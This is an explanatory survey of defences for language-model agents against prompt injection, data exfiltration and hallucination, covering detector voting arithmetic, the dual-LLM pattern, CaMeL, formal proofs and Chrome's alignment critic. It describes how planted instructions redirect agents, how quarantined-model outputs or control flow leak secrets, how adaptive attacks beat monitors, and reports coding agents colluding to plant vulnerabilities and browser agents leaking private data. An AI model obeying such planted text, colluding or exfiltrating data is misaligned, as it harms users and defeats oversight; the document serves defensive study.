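# Dual-LLM and ensemble detectors for screening language-model pipelines against prompt injection, data exfiltration and hallucination

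## The three failures, the two designs and how detector errors combine

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Developers usually build it into a pipeline, which is software that fetches emails, web pages or files, gives them to the model with a user's request, and carries out the actions the model proposes. Three failures are common in these pipelines. The model may obey instructions that a stranger planted in a fetched document, private data may leave the system, and the model may state something false. To catch these failures, some designs add a second language model, and others run several detectors side by side and combine their labels by a fixed rule. A detector here is any component that labels an input, output or action as acceptable or not.

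### One email assistant, step by step

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through ten applications, including an assistant with access to a user's inbox and calendar. A supplier has written with a question, and the user tells the assistant to answer it using recent emails. The model calls a tool, a function that the surrounding software runs for it, and receives the supplier's message. It then searches the inbox, reads what it finds, drafts an answer, calls the sending tool and reports to the user. After every call, the software appends the result to the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next decision. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop of choosing, acting and appending as the general form of a language-model agent.

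Prompt injection enters through the supplier's message. It is any text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email or web page. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to models receiving data and instructions through a single channel. The attacker is a third party, and the person harmed is often the user. Appending everything to the context makes the problem worse because a planted instruction stays there for every later decision. Wen and colleagues tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In tasks of four tool calls, injections succeeded 61% of the time when they entered at the first call, 15% at the second and 6% at the third.

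Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. Here it happens at the tool that sends messages. The answer to the supplier may include confidential project plans, or, in NIST's example, the assistant may forward a batch of emails to an outside address. An injection can cause such a leak, but so can a model that misjudges what a supplier may see, with no attacker involved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user can miss invisible data when reviewing an outgoing message.

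A hallucination is a statement the model makes while drafting that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. For example, the assistant might promise delivery on the 14th when the emails give the 12th or no date at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Hallucination differs from the other two failures because nobody is trying to cause it.

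A detector can run at any of three points in this pipeline: on each fetched text before the model reads it, on each proposed tool call before it executes, or on the finished reply. The choice limits what the detector can find. Screening the supplier's message can reveal a planted instruction, but there is no action to inspect yet. At the sending tool, a detector can compare the recipient and content with what the user asked for. Claims about delivery dates can be checked only after the model has drafted the reply.

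### Separating, checking and voting

A second language model can do two different jobs. In the dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The quarantined model would draft the answer to the supplier, and the privileged model would pass the draft to the sending tool without reading it. This pattern does not need to recognise attacks. A planted instruction can still corrupt the draft, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, but it cannot make the assistant use a different tool.

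A checker model, by contrast, approves or rejects what the first model proposes or produces, so its protection is limited by the accuracy of its verdicts. In a voting ensemble, several detectors examine the same item, and a rule combines their verdicts into one. An any-vote rule flags the item if at least one detector flags it, a majority-vote rule if more than half do, and a unanimous rule only if all do.

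The components in such ensembles vary widely. The learned kind that needs the least computing power is the trained text classifier, a small model that is fitted to labelled examples and gives each text a score. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these, with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Classifiers of this size are small enough to run on everything an assistant fetches.

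An LLM judge is a language model prompted to act as a detector. Liu built two, from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by showing each model the user's request and one tool output and asking whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes". A judge needs no training data of its own, but the question it is asked matters. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, the Qwen judge caught 61% of one group of attacks through code but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu's prompt asked about actions, which may explain some of this gap, but how much is unknown because Liu tried only one wording.

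A probe is a classifier, typically a very simple one, that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while reading) as input rather than the text itself. It adds little computation when the model is reading the text anyway. A known-answer test gives a model the untrusted text along with a small task whose answer the developer already knows, such as repeating a code word. If the model doesn't repeat the code word, the text has probably redirected it.

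Finally, there are deterministic checks, which are rules that ordinary code enforces without model judgment, such as a list of permitted addresses. Rewording an email can't change the result of looking up a recipient on a list. Rules that match suspicious phrases are weaker. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a phrase-matching baseline, which caught 3.5% of injections in the ordinary test set but flagged 23% of harmless prompts that discussed security or resembled instructions.

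### Error rates and the operating point

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad items that a detector flags, and the share it misses is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Most detectors return a score, so the developer must choose a threshold above which an item is flagged. This threshold, called the operating point, sets the trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

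At its default threshold, PIGuard, a 2025 classifier in Liu's test, caught roughly three quarters of the injected AgentDojo outputs but also flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu moved the threshold so that only 1% of harmless outputs were flagged, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected ones. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on the kind of text agents read, caught 82% at the same 1% false-positive rate. A quoted true-positive rate therefore means little without the matching false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) make the related point in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that a detector may score attacks above harmless prompts on average and still block too many legitimate requests at any threshold a product could use.

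The false-positive rate also depends on what the harmless text is about. In Shire and Kim's experiments, a classifier built on DeBERTa-v3, a small text model, flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless inputs but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security or on instructions to models. A company's security team would therefore get false alarms much more often than its sales team. Tuning the threshold could not fix this, because many of the wrongly flagged prompts scored above 0.9, in the same range as real attacks.

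### Three detectors under three rules

Suppose the email assistant runs three detectors on every incoming message, each with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent. If *p* is the chance that one detector flags a given message, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, the chance that at least two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, and the chance that all three do is *p*³. Setting *p* to 0.80 gives the ensemble's true-positive rate, and setting it to 0.05 gives the false-positive rate.

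The any-vote rule misses an attack only if all three detectors miss it, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the ensemble catches 0.992 of attacks. A harmless message gets through only if all three detectors pass it, which happens with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the false-positive rate rises to 0.143. The majority-vote rule catches 0.896 of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.007, and the unanimity rule catches 0.512 with a false-positive rate of 0.0001.

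Majority voting beats the single detector on both counts here because each detector is right more often than not, on attacks and on harmless mail alike. Three detectors that each caught 40% of attacks would catch only 35% by majority. In practice, nine of Liu's fifteen detectors caught fewer than half of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are bad. If one email in 1,000 is malicious, a million emails contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless messages, and the rules give the following results.

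| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.80 | 0.05 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Any vote | 0.992 | 0.143 | 992 | 142,482 | 0.7% |
| Majority vote | 0.896 | 0.007 | 896 | 7,243 | 11% |
| Unanimity | 0.512 | 0.0001 | 512 | 125 | 80% |

Switching from a majority vote to an any-vote rule catches 96 more attacks but raises about 135,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. The extra alarms may be tolerable if a flagged email only goes to a slower, better check, but if every alarm stops the assistant and calls a person, users will switch the system off.

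False alarms are a bigger problem when a task reads many emails, because one can be enough to stop the task. If each task read ten harmless emails, the any-vote ensemble would interrupt 79% of tasks and the majority-vote ensemble 7%. Liu found the same effect in released detectors. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo's clean tasks, and 59.8% of those tasks contained at least one flagged output.

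The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds that any item is bad multiplied by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. That ratio is 7 for the any-vote rule, 16 for a single detector and 124 for the majority. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for invented references in academic papers, points out that ranking tools by this ratio gives the same order at every base rate, while the share of alarms that are real changes a great deal. At a base rate of 2%, only 4% of the entries that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged would be invented, which implies that it flagged invented references at only about twice the rate of sound ones. At the same base rate, 72% of the hypothetical majority-vote ensemble's alarms would be real.

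Shire and Kim calculated what share of alarms was real for two injection detectors they had trained, both of which perform very well on a conventional balanced test. When one input in ten was an injection, 89% of the DeBERTa classifier's alarms were real, as were 81% of the DistilBERT classifier's. At one in 1,000, the figures fell to 7.0% and 3.8%.

The prevalence of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the best measurement of prevalence comes from the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Phrase matching misses unfamiliar wordings, so the true figure is presumably higher. At eight per million, about one majority-vote alarm in 1,000 would be real. The search results also suggest what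 false alarms consist of. Only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches were injections, and the rest included tutorials, documentation and news about prompt injection. Google had the same problem in a web scan it described in April 2026, so it passed phrase matches to its Gemini model and left the final decision to people.

For email, there are counts of prompt injection attempts but no good rate. *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Defender product caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. Neither gives the total number of emails screened, so a developer would have to estimate the base rate from the organisation's own mail. The rate will probably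 differ between a public enquiries address and an internal one.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The voting figures rest on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the detectors err independently. Detectors have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items more often than independent detectors would be. This can be expected when, for example, they share training data or an underlying model. NIST adds that a detection system may fail together with the model it monitors.

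In the example, the combined detectors catch fewer attacks if their errors overlap. Suppose that on a random half of all messages the three detectors always return the same verdict, while on the other half they remain independent. Each detector on its own is exactly as good as before. The any-vote rule now catches 0.896 of attacks instead of 0.992. The majority rule catches 0.848, and its false-positive rate rises from 0.007 to 0.029, so that at one attack in 1,000 only about 3% of its alarms are real instead of 11%. If the three detectors always agreed, they would perform exactly like one detector and cost three times as much to run. Only measurement can settle how far real judges share their mistakes.

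The other assumption is that attacks are static, meaning fixed before the test, rather than adaptive, meaning changed in response to the defence. Most published detection rates come from static attacks. Shire and Kim explicitly restrict their benchmark to them, and Liu calls the detection rates in that study upper bounds for the same reason. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) exceeded 90% for most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

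Some of this damage comes from persistence alone. If an ensemble misses 0.8% of attacks, an attacker who sends 500 unrelated variants, each with that chance of passing, has a 98% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who also gets feedback needs fewer attempts. However, much of what circulates today is crude. Google found mostly pranks and experiments on the web, with little sign of the advanced methods in the research literature, though its count of malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Static detection rates may describe that bulk traffic reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to attacks that target a particular company's data.

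No attacker adapts ordinary hallucinations to evade the checker, so the benefit of combining detectors depends almost entirely on how independent their errors are. Two models that learned the same falsehood from the same web pages will both fail to flag it.

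## The dual-LLM pattern: keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, published in April 2023, Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, proposed a design for personal assistants that does not depend on detecting attacks. Willison (2023) assumed that any model reading untrusted text might obey instructions in it, and asked what an assistant could still do safely.

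In Willison's design, the privileged model has access to the tools and the quarantined model reads the untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the tools, carries messages between the two models and stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can pass these names around, but the controller never shows it the text they stand for.

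### One request, step by step

Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller hands the request to the privileged model, which replies with an instruction to fetch the latest email and call it VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise VAR1. The controller puts the actual text of the email into that prompt.
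4. The quarantined model writes a summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and tells the privileged model that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show the user a short heading followed by VAR2, and the controller fills in the text on the screen.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox. The quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. It may copy the instruction into the summary, in which case the user sees an odd sentence. The privileged model can delete the inbox, but it receives only the summary's variable name, VAR2, and never its text.

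Willison allows one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output never reaches the privileged model. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and pass it on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues build a variant of the pattern on this exception. To collect a month's invoices from a folder, their assistant gives each file to a separate quarantined model, which may answer only yes or no. The most an attacker can do with a malicious file is have it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real invoice.

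### What the pattern costs instead of false alarms

The procedure handles a newsletter and an injection the same way, without classifying either. The pattern therefore has no threshold to tune and no false-positive rate in the ordinary sense. Sending 500 variants doesn't help the attacker, since none of them reaches the model that holds the tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, treats this as the main argument for such designs, because a detector that misses even 1% of injections is a failure by the standards of application security.

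The pattern makes an assistant less useful because the privileged model has to plan without knowing what the emails say. It can arrange for a summary, a translation or a forwarded message, but it can't carry out "do whatever Julia asks in her last email", because the right tool depends on text it isn't allowed to read. Some requests fall in between. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that must read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model could answer yes or no to whether it is a meeting request and return the date as a variable. But a stranger's email would then change the calendar, which is the kind of influence the pattern is meant to prevent. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem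 in this approach.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that some tasks must be excluded. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do. They match the dual-LLM pattern to five of their ten applications, including an email assistant, a booking assistant and a software engineering agent. Users of such an agent go without the excluded tasks even when no one is attacking them.

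The pattern also makes software more complicated for developers, which is the main reason Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" when he published it. If a later feature lets untrusted text reach the privileged model even once, the work of separating them is wasted.

The pattern also leaves the user exposed. If the quarantined model has seen both private data and an attacker's text, it can put the data into a link or an image address, and just displaying the image sends the data out. Willison therefore rules out links and images from any model in that position. The model's text could still persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website. Willison is otherwise sceptical about using models to catch attacks, but he would accept a detector here because it would only show a warning, so a high false-positive rate would do little harm.

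### A correct plan with a corrupted value

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind described a gap in the pattern that Willison had not noticed. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. Only the quarantined model may read the notes, so it extracts both details. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the controller will send the document there.

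Here the injection has changed a value that a planned tool call uses, without adding a new call. The possible damage depends on which values come from untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to email the day's schedule to a boss whose address the assistant already has. A malicious calendar entry can change the body of that email but not its recipient. In Bob's case, an injection can change both the recipient and the choice of document.

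### CaMeL: a program, labels and policies

The DeepMind researchers answered with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For Bob's document the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title = quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
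document = fetch_from_drive(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Labels follow the data, so `address` inherits the untrusted origin of `notes`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as "send email only to trusted recipients". If the extracted address is on the user's list of known contacts, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, it can block the email or ask the user to approve it. Because this check is deterministic, text in the notes cannot change how it applies the policy, even if that text has manipulated the quarantined model's output.

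Willison points out that the pattern could also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own machine could do the quarantined work. The company hosting the privileged model would then see the user's requests but none of the emails.

Narisetty and colleagues and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) both report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, against 84% for an undefended system. Narisetty and colleagues add that these figures come from runs under attack with OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced, and that no injection succeeded among the threats CaMeL is meant to cover. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

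A seven-point loss is small for this much protection, but a benchmark score doesn't capture all the drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. When the user wants to write to a new but genuine contact, the request for approval is effectively a false alarm. The DeepMind researchers warn that users who face such requests all day may start approving everything, and they state that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDyn, a later benchmark with more open-ended tasks, showed that CaMeL and two comparable systems had trouble assigning policies and blocked legitimate work.

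### Machine-checked verdicts

A benchmark can show only that a list of known attacks failed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) examines whether every possible attack would fail, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The paper covers 25 small agents, three of which follow the dual-LLM pattern.

Any such proof needs a definition of a leak that still lets a useful assistant disclose something. An assistant that tells people when its user is free for a meeting gives away private data by design. Dongol therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor (the component that allows or denies each tool call) but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

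Sec(*r*₁) = σ₁, Sec(*r*₂) = σ₂, Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂).

Sec is the user's private data, Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. Two runs leak a pair of secrets if the attacker sends the same thing in both and can tell from what comes back which of the two secrets the user holds. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair of secrets, two runs of the reference agent leak the same pair from the same starting memory and trusted inputs. The reference runs may use a different email from the real ones. So an injection that makes the assistant reveal the user's free hours is not a violation, because an honest meeting request would have revealed them too.

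In the dual-LLM agents, the attacker can't add calls but can choose the quarantined model's answer, which may depend on everything the model was shown. The simplest agent reads the private notes of a user, Alice, and an email from the attacker, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An uncorrupted model would base its reply only on the email, but a corrupted one can quote the notes, which the planned call then sends to the attacker. Dongol proves that this agent, which has no labels, is insecure.

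The next agent runs the same plan with labels in the style of CaMeL. An answer is labelled private if any of its inputs was private, and the monitor refuses to send private values. This agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but it is useless for its task because the monitor also refuses the honest reply. That reply contains nothing from the notes, but its label depends on what the quarantined model was shown, and the monitor cannot tell that the notes had no effect. Alice would see a false positive every time. As Dongol observes, a monitor that denied every call would be secure by this definition, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

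One solution is to show the quarantined model only the email. The labelling rule would then make the reply public, and the model would have no notes to quote. But many replies need both the email and the notes. For example, a supplier's question about a delivery date can only be answered from internal records, and someone then has to decide whether the answer may be sent. Dongol's results on other agents suggest asking the user to approve the exact text of the reply. The contents and order of the messages then reveal nothing new, provided that the model eventually stops obeying injections, though an attacker who can measure the timing of the messages may still learn whether the secret is the same as the approved reply. If the user instead approves the use of the sending tool in general, an injected call can use up that approval first and send the secret.

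The remaining dual-LLM agent shows why labels on data are not enough for every plan. This agent asks the quarantined model a question, branches on the answer, and sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Both numbers are public constants, so every call passes the check. But a corrupted quarantined model can base its answer on the contents of the notes, so the number sent reveals one bit of them to the attacker. The labels don't track this leak because the information travels through the program's control flow, meaning the choice of which line runs next.

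CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel by also labelling values with the conditions they depended on. Dongol modelled the normal mode and left the strict one to future work. Narisetty and colleagues recount that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two working leaks of a similar sort against their system, one of them through errors that an attacker can trigger. Refusals can leak information as well. If the attacker can see the content of a blocked message, for example in an error report, the labelled agent is no longer secure, though seeing only which tool the monitor blocked does no harm.

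### When the acting model reads a summary

Two studies from 2026 tested looser designs, in which the model with the tools reads the quarantined model's output. Willison had warned against this in 2023, because a planted instruction can survive in a summary. The quarantined model still cannot use the tools, but protection now depends partly on how the two models happen to behave.

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026), Cheng and Tsao replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They sent 22,899 different emails that had succeeded in the contest to a single agent built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. With no defence beyond the model's own training, only 649 of them (2.8%) worked. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 against an agent split into a reader,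 which saw the emails and could only store a summary, and an actor, which saw the summary and could send email.

The split alone let through 2 of the 649 attacks (0.3%). A single agent that had to turn each email into a structured record, with fields for sender, subject, summary and action items, let through 92 (14%). No attacks succeeded when the split and the structured record were used together. The difference between the two defenses was largest in the scenario where the attacker wanted budget figures as well as an email. There, the record alone let through 28% of attacks and the split let through none.

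These reductions are impressive, but the baseline makes them look slightly larger than they are. The undefended agent's failure rate on the 649 emails is 100% because Cheng and Tsao selected emails that had worked, and some of those might have failed on a second try even with no defence. They also don't report how well the split agent handled ordinary requests, so any loss of usefulness is unknown. The most telling result may be that injected content reached the reader's summary in 63.7% of cases with both measures in place, which means the actor usually read text that attackers had influenced and happened not to act on it.

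In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (September 2026) tested a similar design in systems where several agents work together. The quarantined model summarises everything that tools return. It is prompted to describe instructions neutrally instead of repeating them, and to add a warning if the text looks suspicious, so it is partly a detector. The table compares this design with a monitor that uses a small model (GPT-5 Nano) to score each action for suspicion and blocks actions that score above a threshold. The first four rows give attack success rates and the last gives the share of harmless tasks completed.

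| Test and model | No defence | Monitor | Dual LLM with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised coding agent plants a vulnerability (GPT-5.4) | 72% | 12% | 48% |
| Two coding agents collude to plant one (GPT-5.4) | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| User asks for malware (GPT-4o) | 11.2% | 0% | 8.8% |
| User asks for harmful actions in a browser (Qwen3-235B) | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| Harmless coding tasks (GPT-5.4) | 55.5% | 52.0% | 46.5% |

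The summaries did about as well as the monitor on harmful browser requests and much worse against the compromised agent. With 50 runs in each condition, the fall from 72% to 48% is uncertain, and part of it may be because an agent working from summaries does worse at everything. The falls for colluding agents and for malware could be due to chance.

These results are unsurprising because the attacks in these tests do not arrive in fetched text. The harmful instruction comes from the user or is in the compromised agent's own prompt, so a summariser of tool results never processes it. ORBIT can simulate indirect prompt injection, but the published experiments do not include it. They are therefore better evidence that separation gives no particular protection against other threats than they are about the threat Willison had in mind, for which they are weak evidence.

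The measured drop in task completion does apply to the dual-LLM pattern. When Hagag and colleagues compared the same harmless coding tasks with and without the defence, the summaries lowered the completion rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14). No other defence in the study measurably lowered it. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents usually found another way to finish. When a summary drops a line of an error message, the agent can't recover in the same way, and this happens with or without an attack.

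### The objection that the attacks were static

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues objected that almost all the evidence for defences that enforce rules outside the model, including CaMeL, comes from static attacks. The same was true of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this type, then ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which is not a dual-LLM system. In Progent, ordinary code checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, ran on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack tailored to mislead the rule-writing model did no better, at 2.6%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

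This is mildly encouraging, though the tailored attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the injection look harmless to the rule-writer also made it less persuasive to the agent. They tried one attack design on one modest model, without automated optimisation, and left an adaptive test of CaMeL to future work.

The objection applies fully to the looser designs. Cheng and Tsao replayed emails that people had written to attack other defences, and nobody had tuned them to survive a summary and then persuade a second model. Injected content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries, so an attacker who knew about the split could try to tailor that content to the second model, which Cheng and Tsao say they did not test. Hagag and colleagues also used fixed attack templates, and they expect that this makes the defences look better than they are.

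This objection has less force against the strict pattern. Dongol's proof for the labelled agent covers every behaviour of the quarantined model, so an adaptive attacker can't find an email that triggers a behaviour the proof missed. No measured attack success rate can give this assurance, however thorough the testing. But the proof applies to a small mathematical model running one fixed plan, and CaMeL's actual code could contain mistakes that the mathematical model does not.

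The proofs also assume that every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the monitor, that outsiders cannot write to the sources the agent trusts, and that nothing the model reads carries over to the next session. An assistant with long-term memory or an uncontrolled browser violates these assumptions. The theory does not cover agents that choose each call as they go, in the loop most developers use today, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference agent.

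The definition has two further limits. It covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes files or pays the wrong person without revealing anything doesn't violate it. It also considers which secrets an attacker could tell apart with some input, not how much one message reveals. Suppose an honest assistant would tell a stranger whether a guess at a secret is right. Under the basic definition, an injection that makes it send the whole secret adds no leak, because enough guesses would have found the secret anyway. Dongol gives a stricter definition that covers this case.

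The proofs also don't cover mistakes by users and developers. Narisetty and colleagues note that labelling schemes treat the user's own input as trusted, so a stranger's text is labelled as trusted if the user pastes it in. Microsoft's FIDES, another system that labels data, trusts any text that a developer forgets to label. And when a task needs the user's approval, an attacker who can't add a tool call can still try to make a bad one look routine.

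## Chrome's alignment critic and OpenAI Guardrails: a second model that checks the first

The dual-LLM pattern keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. That is hard to do in a web browser, because an agent that shops for its user has to read a page before it can choose what to click. In Chrome, Google lets the planner read web pages and shields a second model from them instead. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this second model, the User Alignment Critic, which is built with Gemini and approves or vetoes each action the planner proposes. OpenAI Guardrails, a toolkit released in October 2025, also includes checker models, but they read much of the same text as the model they check.

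### One shopping task

Parker's example is a user who wants a T-shirt. The planner reads the shop's page, which may include reviews and advertisements written by strangers, and proposes adding a shirt to the cart. Before the browser clicks anything, the critic compares metadata about the proposed action with the user's stated goal. They match, so the browser adds the shirt. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the last step.

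Suppose a review on the page contains an injection, and the planner proposes posting the user's home address as a comment. Posting a comment doesn't match the user's request for a T-shirt, so the critic should veto the action whatever the review said. The critic then gives the planner feedback to use in making a new plan. If the planner's proposals fail repeatedly, it can return control to the user. A mistaken veto therefore doesn't have to end the task, and may add only one more round of planning.

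Parker claims that web content cannot poison the critic directly, but an attacker may still be able to influence it indirectly because the planner writes the proposals. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes the text of a comment, a manipulated planner could pass an attacker's words to the critic. Without that text, the critic can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains an address.

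### The layers around the critic

A classifier checks every page the agent opens for injections. It runs at the same time as the planner and blocks actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Parker concedes that it cannot flag everything. The classifier checks the page and the critic checks the action, so their errors should overlap less than those of two detectors reading the same page, but Google has published no measurement of this.

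Other layers limit where the agent can go. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another site's data. An origin is the protocol, host name and port in a web address, so it corresponds roughly to one site. An agent can bypass this protection because it keeps what it reads on one site in its history and can type it into another.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in five other agentic browsers. The agent first handled private data on one simulated site and then visited a second site containing an injection. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the private data to the second site in about two thirds of 150 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, leaked data in 3% to 42% of runs on imitation Reddit pages with GPT-5.4, depending on the source of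 the data, and in 81% to 100% on imitation Google Forms. Leaks also occurred without an attacker. When a page embedded another site's content in a frame and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the page into a text box, the agent copied the embedded data every time.

Chrome's design addresses this problem with two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. A gating function that is not exposed to web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. The browser can then hide frames that come from unlisted sites from the agent, which would prevent the accidental leak that Wang and colleagues observed. But the agent may still move data from any readable site to any writable one. If a task involves both the user's email and a public forum, for example, the agent could post private emails to the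 forum, and only the other layers could stop it.

Wang and colleagues built a stricter alternative, SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to another origin. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard eliminated the violations on their benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%. It would interrupt legitimate work across sites, such as copying ingredients from a recipe into a grocery order.

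Opening a web address can send out private data, so Chrome also applies a deterministic check that restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones. An address made up to include the user's order number would fail this check. A variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant before the agent goes there, including through an automatic redirect.

As a last layer, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot read. The agent is also supposed to pause before purchases, payments and messages, but Parker says only that it "will try to", so this confirmation is less certain than the check against a list.

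A confirmation gives little protection if people don't read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, a programming agent that normally asks permission before running commands. The vendor running the study replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own files. Chrome's users may do better, since a payment is easier to understand than a line of code and confirmations should be rarer. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans they were shown.

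### Chrome's layers at launch and in 2026

When Parker published the design on 8 December 2025, Google had previewed the agent but not yet released it widely. Parker presents the critic, the page classifier, the address check and the confirmations as part of the system, but says Google had initially built a simpler version of the origin lists that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker does not explain whether the agent in that version could read any site or only the sites on that list.

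Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, reports that by August 2026 the critic was working with auto browse, Chrome's name for the agent. Google now offers companies data-loss rules that block transfers of sensitive data to public language models, and access controls that apply an employee's restrictions to the employee's agent. Chrome's history also marks background pages that the agent opened. Berschadski repeats that the browser limits the agent to relevant sites but does not mention a separate read-only list. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reports that Google has extended the agent to paying subscribers in India, on desktop and Android.

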